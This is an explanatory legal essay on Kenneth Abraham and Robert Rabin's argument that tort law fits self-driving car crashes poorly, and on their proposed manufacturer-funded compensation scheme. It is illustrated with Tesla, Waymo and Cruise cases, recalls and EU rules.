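# Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin on why negligence and product liability fail for autonomous vehicles

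## The 2019 article and the accident law it criticises

When a car crash injures someone in the United States, accident law determines who pays. It is part of tort law, the rules that let people sue whoever is responsible for harm they suffer. Under negligence, a driver is liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and under product liability, a manufacturer or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) argued that neither will work well once software does most of the driving. They argued that Congress should eventually replace both, for crashes of self-driving vehicles, with a fund that manufacturers pay for.

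Kenneth S. Abraham, of the University of Virginia, works on torts and insurance. Robert L. Rabin, of Stanford, has written on compensation for tobacco disease and for the September 11 attacks. The policy problem drew Rabin to the subject. "I'm not particularly interested in cars," he said in Stanford Lawyer's *Stanford Law Professor Robert Rabin*. The two are equal co-authors and flipped a coin to decide the order of their names.

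People often date the proposal to 2018 because it circulated for a year before the Virginia Law Review printed it. Abraham and Rabin released a draft with nearly the same argument in March 2018, and in August they condensed it for practising lawyers in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018). The full article followed in March 2019, together with an exchange in the journal's online edition. Calo (2019), in *Commuting to Mars*, called the scheme sensible for how Americans use cars now but doubted that they would keep owning them individually. Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *The Future Is Almost Here*, replied that existing law will govern self-driving cars by default, so waiting is also a choice of legal regime.

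### How the law handles a crash today

By the figures Abraham and Rabin use, car crashes injure about 2.44 million Americans a year and kill nearly 40,000. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, links 94 percent of crashes to "human choice or error", a looser idea than legal fault. In one of its surveys, vehicle defects accounted for only about 2 percent of crashes.

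The usual defendant is a driver. The injured person has to show that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The driver's liability insurer then pays, and plaintiffs almost never pursue the driver's own money. Insurers base premiums largely on the owner and the family members likely to drive the car. Abraham and Rabin think this gives drivers only a weak reason to take care, since the main cost of causing a crash is a higher premium later. Comparative negligence reduces or bars the injured person's recovery according to their own share of the fault.

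Abraham and Rabin count twelve states with no-fault insurance. In these states, injured people claim from their own insurer regardless of blame, and can sue a negligent driver only if their losses pass a threshold, which may be a sum of money or a degree of injury. Many other states add a small no-fault medical benefit without restricting the right to sue.

The manufacturer is a secondary target. To win against one, the injured person must prove a defect. The American Law Institute, a private body that publishes guidance for judges, sorted defects into three categories in its 1998 restatement of product liability law, a project on which Rabin was an adviser:

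- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a brake line that left the factory cracked. The maker is liable however careful it was.
- A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so every unit made to that plan shares it.
- A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning.

Design is the contentious category, and courts have two tests for it. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design, one the maker could feasibly have used, would have cut the risk at acceptable cost. The injured person must usually produce that alternative. In Abraham and Rabin's example, a chainsaw's trigger guard that makes the saw twice as safe as one with no guard may still be defective if a better design was available.

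The consumer expectations test instead depends on whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The restatement rejected it, though many states keep it as an alternative. California's Supreme Court, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), reserved it for cases that users can judge from everyday experience. Abraham and Rabin therefore expect the test to be less useful to someone whose complaint is about an algorithm.

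A recent trial over Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, shows how these rules work. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main design-defect theories were that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and had done too little to keep drivers attentive. Neither theory depends much on how the software interpreted its camera images. The case also concerned harm to a bystander. If the driver had sued instead, the jury's division of fault would have barred any recovery in most states.

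Justine Hsu was driving her Tesla on Autopilot when it hit a median. She lost her suit in Los Angeles in 2023 after the jury attributed the crash to human error. In the Daily Journal's *EV litigation, regulation will continue changing* (2024), her lawyer called product defect "a much heavier load to carry than simple negligence".

### Which cars the argument covers

Abraham and Rabin sort vehicles by the levels of automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, has defined.

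| SAE level | Who drives | The authors' category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does everything | Conventional |
| 1 | The system sometimes helps with part of the task | Conventional |
| 2 | The system does parts of the driving; the human monitors the road and does the rest | Conventional |
| 3 | The system drives and monitors the road in some conditions; the human must take over on request | Conventional |
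| 4 | The system drives and needs no human to take over, but only in certain places and conditions | Automated |
| 5 | The system drives in all conditions that a human could handle | Automated |

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and the robotaxis that Waymo runs in several American cities are Level 4. Abraham and Rabin treat Level 3 cars as conventional, even though they can drive themselves for long stretches, because a human still has to be ready to step in. A Level 3 crash might be caused by the software, a careless takeover or both, and the two say that sorting these out in order to apply a different law to each would be "a game not worth the candle".

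### The argument, step by step

For automated vehicles the reasoning runs as follows.

1. People stop driving. Someone who merely rides in a car has few chances to be negligent, so driver negligence fades as a source of compensation.
2. Crashes continue, though in much smaller numbers (the authors cite forecasts of a fall of 80 to 90 percent). Vehicles now cause most of them, so claims move to manufacturers.
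3. A claim against a manufacturer needs a defect. Warnings about when to take over no longer matter, because nobody takes over, and the typical claim becomes one about the design of the driving software.
4. Judges and juries must then decide, with the help of opposing experts, whether better software was reasonably possible. Such disputes are expensive and hard to decide, and more so when the software keeps changing through machine learning.
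5. Fault and defect therefore become poor tests of who should pay. The law should ask only whether the injury arose out of the operation of the vehicle.

If enough people buy or ride in automated vehicles, claims will shift from drivers to manufacturers almost by definition. Abraham and Rabin's view of software disputes is a prediction, and it contains two complaints. The milder is that litigation over design will be "needlessly contentious and costly". If only this complaint is right, cheaper procedures or better crash data might make the existing law workable. The stronger is that the idea of a reasonable alternative design will become "increasingly indeterminate". In that case, those remedies would not be enough, because even unlimited spending on experts might not produce a principled answer.

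Even then, the conclusion also requires that the answer not be worth the expense of finding it. Abraham and Rabin argue that it isn't, because once hardly any drivers or bystanders contribute to crashes, courts would be examining obscure engineering failures rather than separating careful people from careless ones, and the vehicle's maker could simply bear the cost of the crash.

Abraham and Rabin do not apply this reasoning to Level 3, where they say the defect categories and the usual defences can "in principle" handle claims, if sometimes with difficulty. If the alert that should call the driver back fails to sound, the car has departed from its design and the victim has an ordinary manufacturing-defect claim. If instead the software never recognised that it needed the driver, the claim is about warnings or design, and experts will argue over what the system should have detected. Abraham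 and Rabin regard that as the same kind of dispute as one over a lane-drift alert in a Level 2 car.

They would also keep existing law for automated vehicles until these make up a substantial share of the fleet, provisionally a quarter of all registered vehicles. Until then they want manufacturers and drivers to keep facing lawsuits, partly because they have little faith in regulation. They say NHTSA has been slow to write safety standards and relies on recalls, which it also handles badly. They cite a 2015 audit, prompted by General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which found that the agency's staff were poorly trained and that it did not adequately check the data it received.

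Abraham and Rabin's reasons for waiting concern fairness, politics and what early crashes may teach, but the difficulty of proving a defect does not depend on the size of the fleet. Someone hit by the only robotaxi in town must prove the same thing about its software as someone hit in a city with thousands of them. Crashes from 2025 and 2026 can therefore test what Abraham and Rabin say about proving defects, even though the two would leave those crashes to existing law.

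### Workers' compensation as the model

The article's historical precedent is workers' compensation. A little over a century ago, industrialisation was causing more workplace injuries than tort law could comfortably handle. Labour and management eventually accepted a trade, in which employers paid for work injuries without proof of fault and employees gave up the right to sue them for more. When the Supreme Court upheld New York's version in 1917, it observed that the worker could no longer recover as much as before but now had "a certain and speedy remedy". Abraham and Rabin add that hardly anyone wants to return to the earlier system.

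Abraham and Rabin propose a similar trade for road accidents, with the manufacturer in the employer's place because it controls how the vehicle drives. The comparison is imperfect. Rising injuries pushed employers and workers toward a bargain, whereas Abraham and Rabin expect automated vehicles to reduce injuries, which leaves less pressure for reform. Workers' compensation also developed state by state. Calo uses that history to argue against a single federal scheme, which would stop states and courts from experimenting.

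Abraham and Rabin call their replacement Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, or MER. Congress would create a national fund and charge the makers of automated vehicles, at first by market share and later by how much the fund paid out for each maker's vehicles, so that makers of safer vehicles would pay less. The fund would compensate occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders for bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of an automated vehicle, within set limits and without their having to prove fault or defect. In return, victims would lose the right to sue the manufacturer, except for punitive damages where state law allows them. They could still sue outsiders such as hackers or vandals. The fund would not cover injuries due to an owner's own negligence, such as failing to install software updates, and ordinary insurance would still cover property damage. Abraham told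 the University of Virginia School of Law in 2018 that manufacturers could pass the cost on in slightly higher prices, while drivers would no longer have to buy liability insurance. In the article, he and Rabin are more cautious about insurance and expect owners to need some cover for poor maintenance and the like.

### What the authors have said since

Gregory Keating, a tort scholar at the University of Southern California, recalled in an interview with Puro (2026) that early writers on self-driving cars assumed the technology would need entirely new liability law, but none has emerged.

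Rabin restated the proposal in a 2023 Stanford Law School interview, *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, after California let Waymo and Cruise run paid robotaxis around the clock in San Francisco. He called the arguments "theoretical for the time being" because the new system should begin only when a substantial proportion of vehicles are autonomous, and he expected conventional cars to remain prominent for many years. In December 2024 he told the Daily Journal that a national no-fault system still seemed the best way to compensate victims and encourage safety.

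Between those interviews, Rabin made the victim's task sound easier. In Reuters' *Driverless car problems are outpacing liability laws* (2023), he said that if nothing suggested a woman with a claim over a driverless car had acted improperly, she "wouldn't have to show much more" than that the car behaved unreasonably and that its algorithm had a design defect. But he and Abraham had said that a design defect would be very hard to establish.

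Abraham has come closer to revising the 2019 position. In February 2026, he and Catherine Sharkey, another torts scholar, addressed the "black-box" problem, the inability to see why an AI system acted as it did. *Untangling AI Liability* argues that courts can get around many such obstacles with ordinary standards of reasonable conduct and defective design, including in first-generation cases about self-driving cars. Abraham and Sharkey say these standards work where liability depends on outcomes rather than on the machine's "decision-making" process. That spring, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they were similarly confident that insurers would cover AI liability.

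None of this formally contradicts the 2019 article. Abraham and Sharkey still leave room for legislatures to create compensation schemes, and "first-generation" may refer to the years in which Abraham and Rabin would have kept existing law anyway. But Abraham now expects more of the design-defect standard. In 2019 he and Rabin wrote that differences between driving algorithms would put "overwhelming stress" on conventional analysis. If courts can judge a design by its outcomes, without reconstructing how the software reached its decision, much of that stress disappears, however many automated vehicles are on the road.

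## Why a design defect in driving software is hard to prove

The 2019 article depends heavily on the claim that injured people will struggle to show that driving software was badly designed. Abraham and Rabin give the example of a car that hits a cyclist because its software fails to detect anyone against a bright sky. They cite coverage of a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot when the car hit the white side of a truck trailer under a bright sky. Their hypothetical car is at Level 3, but a cyclist hit by a Level 4 robotaxi would have the same difficulties.

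### The cyclist's possible claims

If the cyclist sued the manufacturer, a manufacturing-defect claim would probably fail because nothing suggests that this car departed from its maker's design. The camera worked, and any other car with the same software would have missed the same cyclist. In *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a plaintiffs' lawyer's advice to colleagues, Cowan (2026) lists a miscalibrated sensor and a corrupted update as examples of manufacturing defects. Those faults affect one car, whereas the glare problem affects the whole fleet.

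A warning claim is even less useful, because nobody could have warned the cyclist, and the passengers in a Level 4 car have no driving to do. Cowan suggests alleging that the company overstated the car's abilities or hid known limits from regulators. That might work against a company that knew about the glare problem, though the cyclist would still have to show that disclosure would have prevented the crash.

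The consumer expectations test looks more promising, since most people would expect a car not to hit a cyclist in daylight. Abraham and Rabin doubt that such a technical claim can satisfy *Soule*'s restriction to everyday experience. But one of the court's examples of something users can judge for themselves was a car that explodes while idling at a stoplight, and a driverless car that hits a plainly visible cyclist may be similar. Abraham and Rabin also think the restriction will stop making sense at Levels 4 and 5, because once software causes nearly all the injuries, its complexity will no longer be a rational reason to refuse compensation.

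Most claims would therefore depend on the risk-utility test. The cyclist would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have detected the bicycle and braked in time. A design that would have prevented this crash may still be unreasonable, because software that brakes on fainter evidence will also brake for more shadows and reflections, and the car behind may not stop. The experts have to compare the two designs across all the driving the cars do. They may also disagree about whether the better design was available when the maker released the software. Abraham and Rabin say that product liability law has settled such "state-of-the-art" disputes elsewhere, but that constantly improving technology may bring them back.

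A design defect is easier to prove if the proposed alternative is a piece of hardware. Marchant and Bazzi explain in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses, can work in the dark because they emit their own signals. Someone hit by a car that had only cameras could propose adding radar or lidar, and a jury could follow the argument. A Waymo already carries both, so someone hit by one would have to argue about its code.

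The plaintiff's burden is lighter in California than Abraham and Rabin's general account suggests. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury. The maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Experts would still disagree about the software, but the maker would lose if the evidence on both sides were equally strong.

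The cyclist could also try to avoid the design question. Under the "malfunction" theory, a jury may infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily happen because a product was defective. Robert Hetsler's modified Ford Mustang exploded in 2017 and burned him severely, and experts never determined the cause. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld his $103 million award over Ford's objection to the jury instruction on this inference. The decision is a limited endorsement of the doctrine because the judges concentrated on the weakness of Ford's arguments, but it shows that a plaintiff can win a large sum without identifying the fault.

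Abraham and Rabin reject the malfunction theory in a footnote, but the footnote concerns hazards that appear too suddenly for any system to handle. The bright-sky crash need not involve such a hazard. If the cyclist was in plain view for several seconds, a jury could reasonably conclude that sound driving software would have avoided the crash. The maker would reply that the software ran exactly as written and that even good software occasionally fails to detect someone. The jury would again have to decide how good the software should have been.

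### When a split-second failure is a defect

Abraham and Rabin use the example of a child who dashes into the road. At some point, they write, such events "simply defy reasonable expectations of engineering design". They ask where that point is and what criteria a court would use to find it, but they leave the question open.

A very similar crash happened in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. An unoccupied Waymo hit a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal crash investigators. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Hit Child Near Elementary School* (2026) reported that the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during school drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph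 to under 6 mph before the impact. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a teaching case for business students, gives the company's estimate that a human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

The software did well compared with a human driver. But in product liability, the comparison is with a better design, and it is easy to imagine one that drives slightly slower. Under steady braking, the distance a car needs depends on the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the difference is 17² − 6², or 253, whose square root is about 16. With the same reaction and the same braking distance, a car travelling at 16 mph would have stopped just short of the child.

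The maker has to choose a speed for every street where a child might appear, even though driving one mile an hour slower looks like a trivial precaution after a crash. Some slightly lower speed would always have spared the latest victim, which is the difficulty Abraham and Rabin describe. Even so, it may be better to examine the car's earlier speed than its split-second reaction. The car reacted quickly, but driving at 17 mph past double-parked cars near a school was more doubtful. A jury could judge that speed much as it would judge a human driver's, without looking at any code.

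### What changes at Levels 4 and 5

Abraham and Rabin expect the risk-utility test to become much harder to apply at these levels. They foresee "largely uniform software", which would leave the cyclist few rival designs to point to. Machine learning keeps changing the code, so the design in dispute might soon be out of date. Trade secrecy might also hide any remaining differences between designs.

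These reasons partly conflict. If everyone's software is nearly the same, there are few secret differences for experts to argue about. Designs also still differ, since Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Constant revision can also help a plaintiff, because each update is an alternative design from the same maker for the same car. If the new version detects the cyclist and the old one didn't, the plaintiff can point to a specific difference, though the parties may still dispute whether the maker could have released the update sooner.

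Trade secrecy is an obstacle. Cowan tells lawyers to expect Waymo to object that its information is proprietary, and calls this the objection "with teeth". He recommends a protective order, a familiar tool in the courts that lets the plaintiff's side see the material while keeping it confidential.

Abraham and Rabin concede, also in a footnote, that recorded data may sometimes make causes easier to find. This concession is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because people can sometimes see what went wrong without reconstructing an algorithm. That was the case after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across an unlit road in Tempe, Arizona. Marchant and Bazzi recount that the car's lidar reportedly detected her six seconds before impact, in time to stop, but Uber had disabled the automatic braking.

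In the bright-sky case, a good log would show whether the software missed the cyclist, mistook the bicycle for something else, or detected it and failed to brake. Engineers could then run the recording through other software to see whether the car would have stopped. But the maker controls the recording and probably the best tools for replaying it. The recording also can't establish how often a system may miss a cyclist in glare and still count as reasonable.

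In 2020, Marchant and Bazzi thought this uncertainty would hurt manufacturers most. An automated vehicle can avoid more collisions than a human driver, so after almost any crash a plaintiff can argue that the vehicle should have avoided it, even if somebody else caused it. They also expected jurors to be harsh on exotic AI and to award punitive damages more often. In one of their examples, a motorcyclist collided with a Cruise car in San Francisco in 2017. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors, which owned Cruise, still settled with him.

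One settlement is weak evidence about juries, and General Motors may have settled to avoid publicity. But if Marchant and Bazzi are right, victims will often win, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't prove a defect. Both can be true only if the standard is so loose that jurors decide by sympathy. In that case, Abraham and Rabin would be right that the test is indeterminate but wrong that victims would lose because of it.

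### Two proposals for a different test

Mark Geistfeld, a torts scholar at New York University, proposed a numerical standard in 2017. A maker would be immune from design-defect claims if premarket testing showed that its vehicle was at least twice as safe as conventional ones and it had warned consumers about the remaining risk. The bright-sky cyclist would lose a design-defect claim against any maker that met those conditions, and neither side would have to argue about the algorithm.

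Abraham and Rabin think this standard is far too low. If automated vehicles cut crashes by 80 to 90 percent, as their sources forecast, they will be five to ten times as safe as conventional ones. A maker could then pass Geistfeld's test with cars that crashed five times as often as the best rival's. Abraham and Rabin add that product liability has never involved comparing a new design with the one it made obsolete. Their chainsaw example made this point, and they make it again with an MRI machine that is twice as safe as the X-ray machine it replaces.

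Geistfeld had partly anticipated this. He meant the comparison with conventional vehicles for a transitional period, and wrote that a different baseline would be necessary once autonomous vehicles became the norm. Abraham and Rabin would keep existing law for much of that transitional period, so the two proposals apply partly to different periods. The later baseline would presumably be other automated vehicles. That would again require comparing rival designs, but crash rates are much easier to compare than code.

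William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, propose judging the software's driving instead of its design. Koopman (2023) summarises their scheme in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*. The law would treat the software as a "computer driver", hold it to the standard of a reasonable human driver and make the manufacturer responsible when it failed to meet that standard. If a robotaxi ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would have to prove that it ran the light, but not why. Product liability would still apply in its more usual role.

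Judging the car as a human driver would help the cyclist a great deal. A careful driver who can't see because of glare slows down, so a car that keeps going has driven badly, whatever its software was doing. The weakness of this standard is that a machine can sometimes do better than any reasonable person. Marchant and Bazzi think a human driver would probably have killed Herzberg too. Under a human standard, but not a design standard, Uber could argue that the car had driven no worse than a person would, even though its lidar had found her in time to stop.

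### How injured people are suing

Widen and Koopman have outlined a statute for states to adopt, but plaintiffs can already plead something similar. Jenifer Hanki says that she was cycling in a San Francisco bike lane in February 2025 when a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo in front of her, and that the impact threw her into a second Waymo moving into the lane. In *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025), her lawyers at Bay Area Bicycle Law allege negligence, strict product liability and two intentional wrongs. Their negligence claim relies largely on traffic law. They say that Waymo let passengers out in a no-stopping zone, into a bike lane, and that breaking traffic rules in this way is negligence in itself.

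The product claim is vaguer. Waymo advertises a Safe Exit system that alerts passengers to approaching cyclists, and Hanki attributes the missing alert to "a malfunction, failure to engage, or design flaw". Her lawyers say that feasible alternative designs existed but don't describe how a better alert would work. This is normal before a plaintiff has seen the company's evidence, but it postpones the task that Abraham and Rabin consider so hard. On the court's cover sheet, the lawyers classed the case as an ordinary auto claim and marked it "not complex".

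Cowan recommends a similar emphasis. He would include product claims but calls them "harder to prove" than negligence claims, which he would base on how the company runs its service. A plaintiff might show that the company operated cars in unsafe conditions or ignored earlier incidents. The bright-sky cyclist could argue that the company knew about the glare problem and kept sending cars out at sunset. Cowan shares Abraham and Rabin's low opinion of design claims, but he thinks existing law gives plaintiffs an alternative.

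Courts have had little chance to decide whether he is right. No reported decision appears to have settled whether a robotaxi's driving software was defective. Waymo's terms require account holders to take injury claims to private arbitration, according to Cowan, and other cases settle. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports the settlement of a suit over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a federal defect investigation. That investigation concerned how Tesla's system, which a human must supervise, performs in sun glare and other poor visibility. A verdict might have shown how a jury handles a case like the bright-sky one.

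The shortage of decisions also makes it harder to rely on courts to adapt. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general tort law can absorb new technologies as judges decide one case after another. The argument is not specific to vehicles, and judges would need robotaxi cases to decide before they could adapt the law to robotaxis in this way.

### Rival designs and recalls as evidence

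A plaintiff who needs an alternative design might use a competitor's design or the maker's own later repair. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use both to analyze a Cruise robotaxi crash in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi then hit her, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Mukherjee and Chang cite published Waymo and Mobileye designs that call for a safe stop, and Cruise's later recall of 950 vehicles. They think this evidence strongly supports the inference that Cruise's design was defective.

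The example is persuasive but easy, because anyone can state the rule that a car should stay put after hitting somebody. Detecting a cyclist in glare depends on perception, and a rival's software may do it better for reasons that no expert can reduce to a rule. The plaintiff could still show by testing that the rival car detects the cyclist, but would then have to prove that the rival's software was at least as safe overall.

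Waymo's June 2026 recall is closer to the cyclist's problem. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that its cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo listed 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

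Waymo was still developing the remedy when it filed its report on June 12, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement (2026). By June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the new software. Waymo says the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be in one. Someone injured in such a zone in May would seem to have a ready-made alternative design, and a jury could easily understand slowing down when unsure. But Waymo did not explain how the software does these things, and it left the form's space for the cause blank.

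In federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would also limit the plaintiff's evidence. It bars using a later repair to prove negligence or a design defect, so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs. A judge may admit the repair to show that a precaution was feasible, but only if the company disputes this. Waymo could concede that better software was possible and argue that the old version was still reasonable. The rule does not cover repairs made before the injury, but that exception is of little use when a company updates its whole fleet in two weeks, because after that no car still runs the old software. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the rule applies to recalls required by regulation.

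California law is again more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state Supreme Court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a danger in place just to keep a repair out of evidence. If Waymo later improved Safe Exit, Hanki could therefore cite the change in her product claim, but not as proof of negligence. This is a reason to take the product claim more seriously than Cowan's advice implies, at least when the maker has already fixed the fault that caused the injury.

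### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union has kept the defect requirement but made it easier to satisfy. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Courts must presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. They must also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. The maker may rebut any of these presumptions.

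The bright-sky cyclist would have a much better chance under these rules. A maker that withheld its logs would risk losing the case for that reason alone, and one that produced them might reveal an obvious malfunction. The presumption helps less when the logs are clear and the parties disagree only about how well a car should detect objects in glare. The directive defines a defect by the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a judge would still have to decide how much safety that is. Cars already on the European market stay under the old rules, and the first judgments on driving software under the new ones are probably some years away.

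## The years when human drivers and automated cars share the road

Human drivers will share the roads with automated cars for decades. Some crashes will involve a car that a person and a machine were both controlling, and others will involve a human-driven car and an automated one. In either case, a court may have to weigh a person's carelessness against a design defect, which is hard to prove even on its own.

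### Handing control back to the driver

When a Level 3 car fails to tell its driver to take over, the injured person's claim depends on the cause of the failure. Abraham and Rabin treat an alert that fails to sound as an ordinary manufacturing defect, so the injured person only has to prove that it failed and that this caused the harm. If the software failed to predict that it could not handle, say, a narrow mountain road or a storm, experts must argue about whether it should have.

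A driver who responds slowly to the alert creates a second dispute. Suppose the driver takes eight seconds to respond and the car hits a pedestrian. The jury must decide whether a reasonable driver would have reacted sooner. It may also have to decide whether the maker should have expected the delay, since the car had been letting the driver ignore the road. If both were at fault, the jury has to divide the blame between them.

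No Level 3 car was on sale when Abraham and Rabin wrote. Mercedes-Benz has since sold one in the United States that gives the driver ten seconds to take over, during which a car travelling at 40 mph covers almost 600 feet. Ten seconds is ample warning of a motorway exit, but it doesn't help if the software detects an obstacle late.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict to divide blame between a driver and a driving system is the one against Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The car was using Autopilot, which is driver assistance rather than automated driving, and the driver was supposed to watch the road throughout.

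On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, Claims Journal (2026) reported. His car hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had been standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) stressed that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control.

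Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the design and warning claims go ahead. McGee admitted he had not been driving safely, but she held that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had testified he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

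The plaintiffs said that Tesla should have designed the car differently in three ways:

- Geofencing, a software limit on where a feature works, would have kept McGee from using Autopilot on that road.
- A camera would have checked that he was watching the road. Tesla's system monitored only his hands on the wheel.
- Automatic braking would have responded to objects outside the car's lane.

The jury accepted all three theories, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal. Tesla says no car on sale in 2019 had all these features and none could have prevented the crash. The Chamber adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane would also brake more often for threats that aren't there, the same trade-off as in the bright-sky case.

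The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put compensatory damages at $129 million, and Tesla owes only its own share:

- $129 million × 0.33 = $42.57 million in compensatory damages
- $42.57 million + $200 million in punitive damages = $242.57 million

The division of fault may also determine how much of the punitive award Tesla has to pay. Tesla first argues that it should pay no punitive damages. Its fallback argument is that Florida caps them at three times the compensatory damages left after the reduction for McGee's fault, which would make the cap about $128 million. If the cap were based on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, it would be $387 million, and the award would fit under it.

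Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the Chamber's coalition asked that court to reverse the whole judgment, while the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief against the punitive damages alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

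Abraham and Rabin would keep existing law for cars like McGee's. The trial gives some support to their view that this law is adequate, since the jury didn't have to study an algorithm. But it is hard to see how the evidence could yield 33 percent rather than 25 or 40, and each percentage point was worth $1.29 million in compensatory damages alone. The split would also be harder to predict at Level 3, where the driver may look away until the car signals for a takeover, than at Level 2, where looking down for a phone is plainly careless.

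### Crashes between the two kinds of car

Abraham and Rabin expect three types of accident once automated vehicles are on the road, and they call the last type "pure". The right-hand column shows how each type would be handled after the start of MER, their proposed manufacturer-paid fund.

| Accident | What collides | Who would compensate the injured |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Two conventional vehicles | Drivers, insurers and manufacturers, under existing law |
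| Mixed | A conventional vehicle and an automated one | MER for people in the automated vehicle; one of three options for people in the conventional one |
| Automated only | Two automated vehicles, or one that crashes alone or hits a pedestrian or cyclist | MER |

Abraham and Rabin expect mixed accidents, those between automated and conventional cars, to predominate at first, but they discuss them last because manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) is easier to explain without them. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of all cars were automated and cars collided at random, 37.5 percent of two-car collisions would be mixed (2 × 0.25 × 0.75) and about 6 percent would involve two automated cars (0.25 × 0.25). Six in seven of the two-car collisions involving an automated car would therefore also involve a conventional one. The mixed share would be even higher if, as seems likely, automated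 cars are better at avoiding each other than at avoiding conventional cars.

The rule for people in conventional cars is therefore a large part of the scheme. Abraham and Rabin consider three options for it without choosing one.

One option is to let people hurt in collisions with automated cars keep their present right to sue. The automated car would rarely have a negligent human driver, so most of them would have to prove a defect in the car, often in its driving software. That would preserve the litigation that manufacturer enterprise responsibility (MER) is meant to end.

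The second option is to let them claim from MER. Abraham and Rabin discuss the objection that people in conventional cars would have paid nothing toward the fund, and answer that pedestrians wouldn't have either. They find it harder to answer the objection that a drunk or distracted driver who helped cause the crash could also claim, which they call "a powerful concern". As a compromise, they suggest excluding a driver whose negligence was egregious if the automated car barely contributed, as when someone rear-ends it while it is nearly stopped. This is sensible, but somebody would have to decide how careless the driver was and how much the automated car contributed, so part of the old dispute over fault would return.

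The third option is to make owners of conventional cars insure themselves against injury in such crashes. Manufacturers would then pay nothing for these injuries, even when their technology was partly to blame, and would have less reason to prevent them. Some owners would also go without cover. Abraham and Rabin cite a 2015 estimate that 13 percent of drivers lacked the liability insurance their states required.

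Abraham and Rabin would prefer to abolish the right of people in the automated car to sue a careless conventional driver. If that proved politically impossible, these people could sue for losses that MER did not cover.

MER is harder to apply when a human driver and an automated car both injure a pedestrian. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a human driver hit a woman before the robotaxi dragged her. MER would presumably cover the injuries from the dragging, but Abraham and Rabin do not explain how to divide a victim's injuries between the fund and an ordinary negligence claim against the driver.

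### The 25 percent trigger

Abraham and Rabin would start Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) when 25 percent of all registered vehicles are at Level 4 or 5. They want to wait because it would be unfair and politically difficult to put a small number of new vehicles under very different rules from the rest. Early crashes may also raise problems that nobody can anticipate.

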